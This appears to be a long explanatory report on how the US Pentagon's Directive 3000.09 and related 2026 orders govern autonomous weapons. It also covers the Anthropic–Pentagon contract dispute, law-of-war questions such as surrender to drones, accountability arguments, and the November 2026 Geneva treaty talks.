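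The directive specifically addresses changes in a weapon's "operating states". A truck-hunting drone might have three: searching, waiting for approval and striking. A table called a state transition matrix records which state can follow which. In a semi-autonomous drone, the entry for going straight from searching to striking is "no". An update that changes this entry to "yes" makes the drone capable of acting as an autonomous weapon, though its airframe, camera and warhead are unchanged. Under the directive, such a change "may" require new operational tests of the whole system.

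The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as bringing the risk of unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so officials still have to decide what is acceptable. Proving a low rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone picks a wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, testers need about 300 attacks in a row without a wrong target:

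0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the software changed every week and each version needed a new set of 300 test attacks, testers would have to run 15,600 a year. Many of these can be simulated, and the directive calls for simulation whenever feasible. But the software may recognise a simulated truck more easily than a real, muddy one under a tree.

An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives some idea of how well the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. The audit surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may just mean that they had looked properly. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the software after deployment, according to KJZZ's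 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten projects are too few to judge the other 290, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines also come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, distinguishes that from a binding instruction. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy, so understaffed oversight is a problem for weapons too.

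### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a person "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. But the directive's policy section and definitions don't require this. They define weapons that attack without further operator intervention and explain how to get them approved.

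A general rule would prohibit the automatic modes of defensive guns that have to fire within seconds, and any drone that selects targets after jamming has cut its link. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

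Critics object that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum. Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The standard is hard to enforce because it is hard to name an officer's decision that would clearly break it. But a rule that a person must approve each strike can also be weak. An officer who approves a target after two seconds satisfies that rule, even though a reviewer could reasonably find that he had not exercised appropriate judgment.

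The directive may so far have been stricter in practice than its wording. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report that the military has deployed one. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed this.

### The April doctrine and the June order

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carries its report. A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from management by consent to management by exception, at least for some actions. "Actions" could mean strikes or just sending a drone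 to take another look.

Another passage goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and an appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It recognises that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

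The doctrine matters because commanders train and plan by it, but it does not approve any weapon. A drone that initiates its own strikes would still have to go through the directive's reviews unless an exemption applied. The Joint Staff described the revision as the result of a process lasting several years, so it was not simply a response to the war with Iran.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system would meet that definition even if a person only watched it and could step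 in. The memorandum does not specify whether the directive should keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The deadline was 3 September 2026. Neither an official text of the new directive nor a report of one appears to have become public by early December, so it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the directive. It must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but that notice need not be public.

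### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, provide fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

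If courts and officials took the supervision requirement literally, it would be stricter than the current directive. A drone without a radio link can operate within limits set before launch, but nobody can supervise it or take manual control after launch. Still, the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it probably did not intend to ban such drones. The final wording would have to specify whether limits set in advance are enough.

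The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more for the department to decide. It was unclear in October whether the final bill would include another Senate provision, for a robotics command, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Funding may matter as much as the wording of the rules. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds, according to Liang.

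### Would a faster process be safer or more dangerous?

The first argument for revising the directive is that defensive weapons can't protect soldiers while they await approval. Suppose a new gun would save two soldiers a month, a review takes six months, and skipping the review would leave a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 20 people. Waiting for the review would result in 12 deaths and prevent an expected two. If the gun would save only one soldier in the whole six months, the review would be expected to prevent more deaths than the delay causes. The Pentagon has not published figures that would show which case is typical.

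Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a memo of 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed. Officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and complete the longer-term paperwork later. Most of these changes speed up the process without lowering the standard for tests, which suggests the Pentagon can cut much of the delay without weakening Directive 3000.09. The interim approvals are riskier, because soldiers may use a weapon before its documentation is complete.

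Supporters of revision also argue that the directive's categories are out of date. The directive classifies weapons, but several machines can now share one decision. One drone might find a truck, software at headquarters might choose it as a target, and a second drone might destroy it. The second drone attacks only the target it is sent, and the headquarters software is arguably not a weapon, so neither fits the definition well. Just Security raises a related problem with "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months.

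Some groups that favour stronger safeguards welcomed the update, which shows that people can want a new directive without wanting a weaker one. For example, Rocco responded favourably for the advocacy group ARI in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

Opponents worry mainly about the 90-day deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could cut testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego (2026) warned of accidental attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and said allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could even manipulate a poorly tested weapon to provoke such an accident. The risk is plausible, since decoys and false signals already fool targeting software, but Gallego gave no example of an enemy doing this for political effect.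 He also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and he told NOTUS that the existing directive was meant to adapt to new technology. Even so, he wants Congress to protect the human role by law. That seems sensible because a new defence secretary can rewrite a directive much more easily than a statute, and a commander's interest in reliability may weaken when an enemy is advancing.

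### Semi-autonomous by policy only

Some weapons that could act alone count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy leave the choice of target to a person. The clearest example is Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own but wait for an operator's decision. Just Security gives this reliance on doctrine and policy as one reason to doubt that the Pentagon's categories are precise enough.

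The directive partly deals with this. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review, and a commander may not modify or use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But the review isn't required if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. A weapon can arguably still avoid it if engineers leave the capability in the software and the Pentagon states that nobody will use it.

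How serious this is depends on what prevents soldiers from switching on the autonomous mode. If only an order forbids it, a unit under attack could switch it on in seconds. If activating it requires new code signed by an authority outside the unit, the restriction is much stronger. A better rule would require the review whenever soldiers could enable autonomous attack in the field, whatever the Pentagon intends. That would mean more reviews, including for weapons that no one ever uses that way.

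### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so the British phrase is about as flexible as the American one. Press reports suggest that Britain may relax the requirement for people to select targets, though such reports are much weaker evidence than a published change of policy. Britain could do much of this under the existing policy by accepting a search area and a list of target types as sufficient involvement.

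Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, though its former defence minister said the armed forces had tried out such drones in Crimea. Both can be true if "fielding" excludes tests and experiments, as it does in the US directive. The difference is clear in peacetime, but a trial against real enemy positions can kill people just as operational use does.

Russia has opposed binding limits more openly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it accepted that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off, but insisted that each state should decide the form of human control. A higher-level control system can be automatic, so this wording does not guarantee that a person can intervene. If people's choices before launch count as control, the wording would permit the drones that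 Ukraine says it recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

China's 2022 paper for the same talks sounds stricter because it calls some autonomous weapons unacceptable. It describes them by five features: they are lethal, they work without human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon is covered. For example, a drone that selects its own targets would not be covered if its operators could switch it off.

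| Country | Stated human role | May software select the target? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of judgement | Yes, usually with senior approval |
| Britain | Context-appropriate involvement | Apparently, if people set suitable limits |
| Ukraine | Human involvement in fielded weapons | Officially no, though it has tested such drones |
| Russia | Control in a form each state chooses | Yes |
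| China | Control that excludes a narrow class of weapons | Probably, outside that class |

The United States has published by far the most detailed procedure, so outsiders can find its loopholes more easily than those of Russia or China. American policy is not necessarily the loosest, because a government that publishes only a short statement of principle may have strict secret rules or no rules at all.

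### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit than the directive through its contract. It supplied its language model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks but did not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the two limits.

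The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that they might one day be important for national defence and did not object to them on principle. Anthropic also said that its two limits had not hindered the military's work so far.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may conduct. Elected leaders and commanders answer for those decisions, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a company how it interprets a contract. The two sides were arguing about who could change the limit later. If both meant what they said, the clause would have changed very little about how the military used Claude at the time.

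On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. By law, that label is for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract, because other defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude in their military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different early results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the government's freedom to choose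 its suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses. Neither interim ruling required the court to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

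### Can a supplier's terms govern weapons?

A supplier has the most influence over the military when the military has no good alternative. Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the United States cannot replicate the technology it buys from AI companies or easily walk away from it. Such a company also knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and its contract can forbid a dangerous use long before Congress passes a law.

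The companies' influence may not last. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. If the Pentagon demands that every supplier allow "any lawful use", it will favour those that agree. It can also adapt models that anyone may download. A company may also be unable to see how soldiers use its software on a classified network.

Many weapons do not need a leading AI company. The Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia carried ordinary Nvidia minicomputers, which can run target recognition without a large language model. Once a product is widely available, its maker's terms also do little to restrict how it is used at the front. Hypershell says it does not sell its exoskeletons for military use, but Ukrainian gunners have them.

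A contract would also have to define what it forbids. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not cover software that recommends targets to people, and press reports say the military used Claude inside Maven during the campaign against Iran. Officials reportedly blamed the strike on the school in Minab partly on reliance on software, which the limit would not have prevented. To cover such cases, a contract would have to regulate how officers check targets, and a software company is badly placed to supervise those checks.

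There is also a fair democratic objection to company limits, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a board that forbids autonomous weapons this year may permit them after a change of owner. The objection is strongest when a supplier could switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker when both sides agreed to a limit before the contract began, since the government was free to buy elsewhere. The June memorandum mainly addresses the risk of a shutoff during battle, whereas "any lawful use" also removes limits agreed in advance. A supplier's terms can work as a temporary safeguard while the law is unsettled, but they can't replace rules that apply to every supplier.

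### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack. The rule would apply to every supplier, with exceptions for urgent defence. Its main advantage is that investigators could use a weapon's log to check whether five seconds had passed, whereas they could not use one to check whether an officer's judgement was "appropriate".

Five seconds is enough to catch some errors. An operator watching live video could notice a red cross on a truck's roof and press the abort key, but would not have time to find out whether a satellite photograph is out of date or whether a warehouse has become a furniture store. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres in that time, so it would have to start the wait early or circle.

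The rule would also have to state how to count the seconds. If ten drones send requests at once and all ten five-second periods run simultaneously, the operator has an average of half a second for each. If each target gets its own five seconds, the last drone waits 50 seconds. Only the second method gives the operator time to look at every target, but a unit under pressure would most want to avoid it.

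The five-second minimum would hardly matter for targeting staff, even if Congress extended it to software like Maven. One person spending five seconds on each proposal could approve 720 an hour, and a staff of 20 would have more than a minute for each even at Maven's full claimed capacity. There is some danger that officers would come to treat five seconds as all the law requires.

The requirement for a human decision could have a much larger effect than the five-second figure. When a drone has lost its link, no one can decide on a target it has just found, so outside the exceptions the rule would forbid the attack, however carefully officers had set the drone's limits before launch. Congress would have to decide whether it wants that ban, because armies are developing such drones for places where the link fails. If it only wants better decisions, it could require a named person to check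 each planned target against a recent, independent source, and keep the five-second rule for attacks that operators watch live.

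## International law, responsibility and the treaty talks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons and binds both sides in a war, whereas a five-second rule or a contract clause would bind only the army that accepted it. States disagree about whether these weapons need their own rules, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a treaty.

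Most existing rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and requires them to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful.

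A separate rule forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does not keep fighting or try to escape. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the ban on killing an enemy who has surrendered is much older and binds them too.

Whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to follow these rules with less information than usual. The user may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

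### A drone and a surrendering soldier

Suppose the brigade sends an unsupervised drone to attack soldiers along an enemy-held tree line. After 20 minutes the drone finds a man with a rifle and dives at him at 25 metres a second. When it is 100 metres away, he drops the rifle and raises his hands. The drone has four seconds to recognise that he is surrendering and turn away.

Soldiers may also raise their hands to climb out of a trench or throw a grenade. Others surrender by waving a cloth or lying down, and a badly wounded man may be unable to signal at all. Engineers could make the drone break off its attack at any possible sign of surrender, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands at every drone and run once it had gone.

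It is also unclear what surrendering to a drone means when nobody is there to take a prisoner. The US Defense Department's law of war manual adds a condition that the other side be able to accept the surrender. Under that condition, a drone far from any friendly troops might never have to spare anyone. Additional Protocol I has no such condition in its definition of persons hors de combat (out of the fight), and the lack of anyone to take him prisoner seems a poor reason to kill a man who has thrown away his rifle.

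Officers can make some of the necessary judgements before launch, but others depend on later facts.

| Judgement | What officers can do before launch | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target lawful? | Choose an area the enemy holds and the kinds of target | Residents return, or friendly troops advance |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Estimate the blast, the civilians nearby and the target's value | A bus stops beside the target, or the target loses its value |
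| Has the person surrendered? | Test whether the software recognises signs of surrender | The person's behaviour |
| Should the attack stop? | Set a time limit and conditions for breaking off | A ceasefire begins, or headquarters discovers a mistake |

Whether a strike is proportionate can change even when the drone's camera image does not. Destroying an ammunition truck may have great military value at noon, an hour before an enemy assault, but little at two o'clock if the enemy has called the assault off. A drone launched at noon with permission to risk two civilian deaths would still apply that limit at two o'clock.

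An artillery crew's information is perhaps a minute old when the shell lands. If a drone searches for 30 minutes before it strikes, the officers' last judgement may be half an hour old. Officers can reduce the risk that conditions have changed by shortening the search or choosing an area where little changes. Half an hour may be acceptable over a stretch of sea with only warships in it, but far too long over a road that refugees use.

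These rules require the people who plan an attack to comply whatever weapon they use, but they don't expressly require a person to approve each strike. An unsupervised drone is therefore easiest to use lawfully against a target such as an isolated radar, and hardest to use lawfully against individual soldiers, because they may surrender after it is launched. Tank crews can surrender too, but they usually have to climb out first, which is easier to see.

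### Who is to blame when the machine is wrong

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies can fight a just war only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He was writing about machines that learn from experience, choose their own targets and act more independently than most of today's drones.

Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be blamed. The programmers cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, and they may have warned the army about its limits. The commander ordered the use of the machine, but did not choose the target and could not have known what the machine would choose. The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed and that using such weapons would therefore be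 unethical. Lawyers face a similar difficulty, because a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires.

The main reply is that commanders are responsible for what they deploy. *Warfare* describes today's weapons as tools, however independently they work, and suggests that the person who decided to use one is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It accepts that this reply is weakest when a machine acts unpredictably.

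Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one ambulance in 20 for a military truck, and an officer sends it down a road that leads to a field hospital. It hits an ambulance. The officer knew about the risk, so it is fair to blame him, and Sparrow's argument has little force. Convicting him of a war crime could still be difficult. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused intended the result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The chance of at least one hit depends on how many ambulances the drones meet:

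1 ambulance: 5 per cent

20 ambulances: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

100 ambulances: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

The officer who sent one drone could say that he didn't expect it to hit an ambulance. A general who orders hundreds of such flights practically knows that some will, although he may never see where it happens. The case against the general is stronger, even if investigators can identify the officer more easily.

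Now suppose the drone passed 300 realistic tests without choosing a wrong target. It then destroys a greenhouse and kills the farmer inside, because low sun on the frame made it look like a rocket launcher. Nobody had seen this error before, and the officer followed every instruction. Blaming him would be unfair, as Sparrow says. The state may still have to pay compensation, because it is responsible for its armed forces' violations even if no one is convicted. However, lawyers could dispute whether an honest mistake is a violation.

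Sparrow's argument doesn't entirely succeed here either. The officials who approved the drone could not have foreseen the greenhouse, but they could have known that 300 clean tests do not rule out an error rate of nearly 1 per cent. They chose to accept the risk of undiscovered errors, and they can be held responsible for that choice. Once the army learns about the greenhouse, it can foresee the same error.

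For current weapons, the more practical danger is that the wrong person gets blamed. Hawley believes this happened to the officer in charge when Patriot shot down the F-18. Responsibility can also be unclear when no autonomous weapon is involved, as in the dispute over who should have noticed the old data behind the Minab school strike.

### Ban, regulate, rely on existing law or permit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. A group of ten countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, went further and called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch,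 2021).

Many supporters of a ban object on principle to a machine deciding to kill a person because his shape or behaviour matches a pattern in its software. The surrender example also gives them a practical argument. But they have difficulty defining what a ban should cover. For example, a drone that attacks motorcycles will kill the riders, yet its owner can truthfully say that it was programmed to recognise only motorcycles.

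Other governments would allow more of these weapons under "meaningful human control". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, take this to mean that somebody follows and understands the weapon's behaviour in real time, can intervene if it goes wrong, and is accountable for the result. By that definition, a drone without a radio link is not under meaningful human control during flight. Others would accept limits set before launch as meaningful control, if they strictly restrict the time, place and target type. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, each army could choose its own interpretation.

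Negotiators in Geneva have moved to the slightly different phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a March report on their draft by Al-Monitor (2026). According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind, but the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

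The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that people remain accountable for how they design and use a weapon. On this view, a fixed standard of control might suit a slow drone over a city but not a gun that defends a ship, and it would put armies that obeyed it at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. The Lieber Institute's article warns that a strict standard could force operators into constant manual control. This seems exaggerated, since "context appropriate" hardly means the same control everywhere. The article also criticises the American position, arguing that the flexible standard risks becoming a formality without stronger safeguards such as minimum review procedures.

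Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and repeated that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied, in effect, that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

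In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for a more ambitious use of autonomy because he thought robots might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the rules and block any that broke them. He also expected robots to report violations. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

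Several of these advantages don't need autonomy. The operator of a piloted drone is also out of danger and can hold fire, and the drone's video records what happened. Autonomy would have to add better judgement under the same conditions, and armies have not published error rates showing that it does. An ethical governor would also need to identify civilians before it could apply the rules. Arkin did not claim that robots had reached this standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they did.

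Better evidence would settle only part of this dispute. If a large, fair trial showed that autonomous drones killed half as many civilians as piloted ones, people who oppose them because of errors would have good reason to change their minds, but the result would not address the objection of those who think no machine should select a person to kill.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the word "control" is too narrow for robots that carry out complex tasks on their own, because it suggests that a person manages every detail. Their alternative draws on mission command, which many Western armies say they follow. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

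Hepworth and colleagues use Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control mainly concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under meaningful human command, an officer might order a group of drones to stop supplies reaching the front without endangering a nearby village. The drones would choose their own routes and timing, but the officer would remain responsible for the result.

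This describes the human role well when one person directs dozens of machines, and it keeps attention on the officer who gives the order. But mission command works because a lieutenant can understand why the village matters. If he learns that refugees have moved into a barn outside it, he will probably spare the barn too, even though his orders didn't mention it. A drone would need a rule or training that covered such a case. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts.

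The proposal also leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether the officer must be able to intervene or need only state a purpose and a level of risk. Meaningful human command could permit the unsupervised drone at the line of trees if stating these is enough, but requiring the ability to intervene would bring it close to what supporters of human control already want.

### What people in nine countries accept

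Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The mildest included analysing satellite images for supply routes and recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

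That system had the least support in every country. People also preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and support fell as the software did more on its own. But Jungherr and colleagues found no general rejection of military AI. The best predictor of support across all six uses was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by a favourable attitude to military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

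Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some respondents may think their country needs a dangerous technology because other countries will have it.

The results support the claim that people care about human control over killing, but they don't show that the public wants a particular treaty. The question about the autonomous system omitted its error rate, whether it attacked people or empty vehicles, and whether somebody could switch it off. Each use also involved a different task, so the ratings may partly reflect whether people prefer evacuation routes to air strikes. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

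### From the September text to the November conference

States negotiate rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. It has five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

The consensus rule has stopped the talks before. In 2021 an expert group failed to adopt a substantive report, largely because Russia, India and Cuba opposed it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The chair could only issue the draft as his own summary. In 2023 states narrowed the group's task, asking it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase meant that no state had to agree to a treaty in advance.

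The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability measures. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

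The description determines which weapons any later rules would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, described weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the last day of the September talks, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the revised description. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had rejected wording based on what a weapon was designed for.

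This is stricter than the American directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by what it "is intended" to do. An Altius drone that could run a whole mission alone would fall under the Geneva description even if its users always chose the target. In den Bosch also said that a "specific group of targets" means targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation. As in the American definition, choosing a whole class such as "tanks" does not count.

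States still differ widely despite the agreement. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has, that human judgement and control are not new legal standards, and that the elements should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Much of the text could therefore be compatible with what armies already do.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the elements into a protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft by the end of the year. In the same month, 163 states supported a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly has passed such resolutions since 2023. The previous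 year's draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), had 21 sponsors.

The counts of supporters differ because they measure different things.

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | The October resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument |
| 130 | A new treaty, in Løvold's count |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a short time, at the November conference |
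| Over 70 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text |

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on the proposed timetable, according to Khaama Press, so the seven-country plan failed. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that a majority wanted a binding agreement but that countries with the technology were reluctant. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

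Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on "develop" instead. An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for one. Both are partly right, because the experts may now write a complete instrument and not just its elements, but the countries that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

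Supporters have other routes, including Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. But a statement of readiness is not a formal request for a conference, and a conference could still be blocked by a lack of consensus.

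States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Al-Monitor notes that several European countries have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join might make these weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but it would not directly restrain the armies most able to build them.

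### What a treaty could verify

A ban on blinding lasers covers a recognisable device, but a rule about the human role might depend on one setting in a drone's software, which its owner can change in minutes. Under the capability test from September, rules could apply to any drone that can select and attack targets by itself, whatever setting its owner normally uses. This partly avoids the problem, because inspectors would not have to prove that anybody had switched off the approval step.

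The test creates a different problem in borderline cases. A drone with a camera, a small computer and target lock already has nearly all the parts it needs to select its own targets. If it lacks only a new program, negotiators have to decide whether it counts as capable now or only after the update. Counting it now would cover a large share of the strike drones in Ukraine, while waiting for the update would make the rule depend on software again.

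Some possible rules are much easier to check than others.

| Possible rule | Evidence outsiders could get | How its owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A person must be able to stop the attack | A receiver in the wreckage, or a demonstration | Software that ignores the stop command |
| The weapon may not select people | Code or target images from a recovered drone | A new classifier, or encryption |
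| A person must approve each target | Records of approvals | False or missing records |
| No use in towns | Craters, wreckage and witnesses | Claiming that a person chose the target |
| Legal review before use | A published summary | A superficial review |

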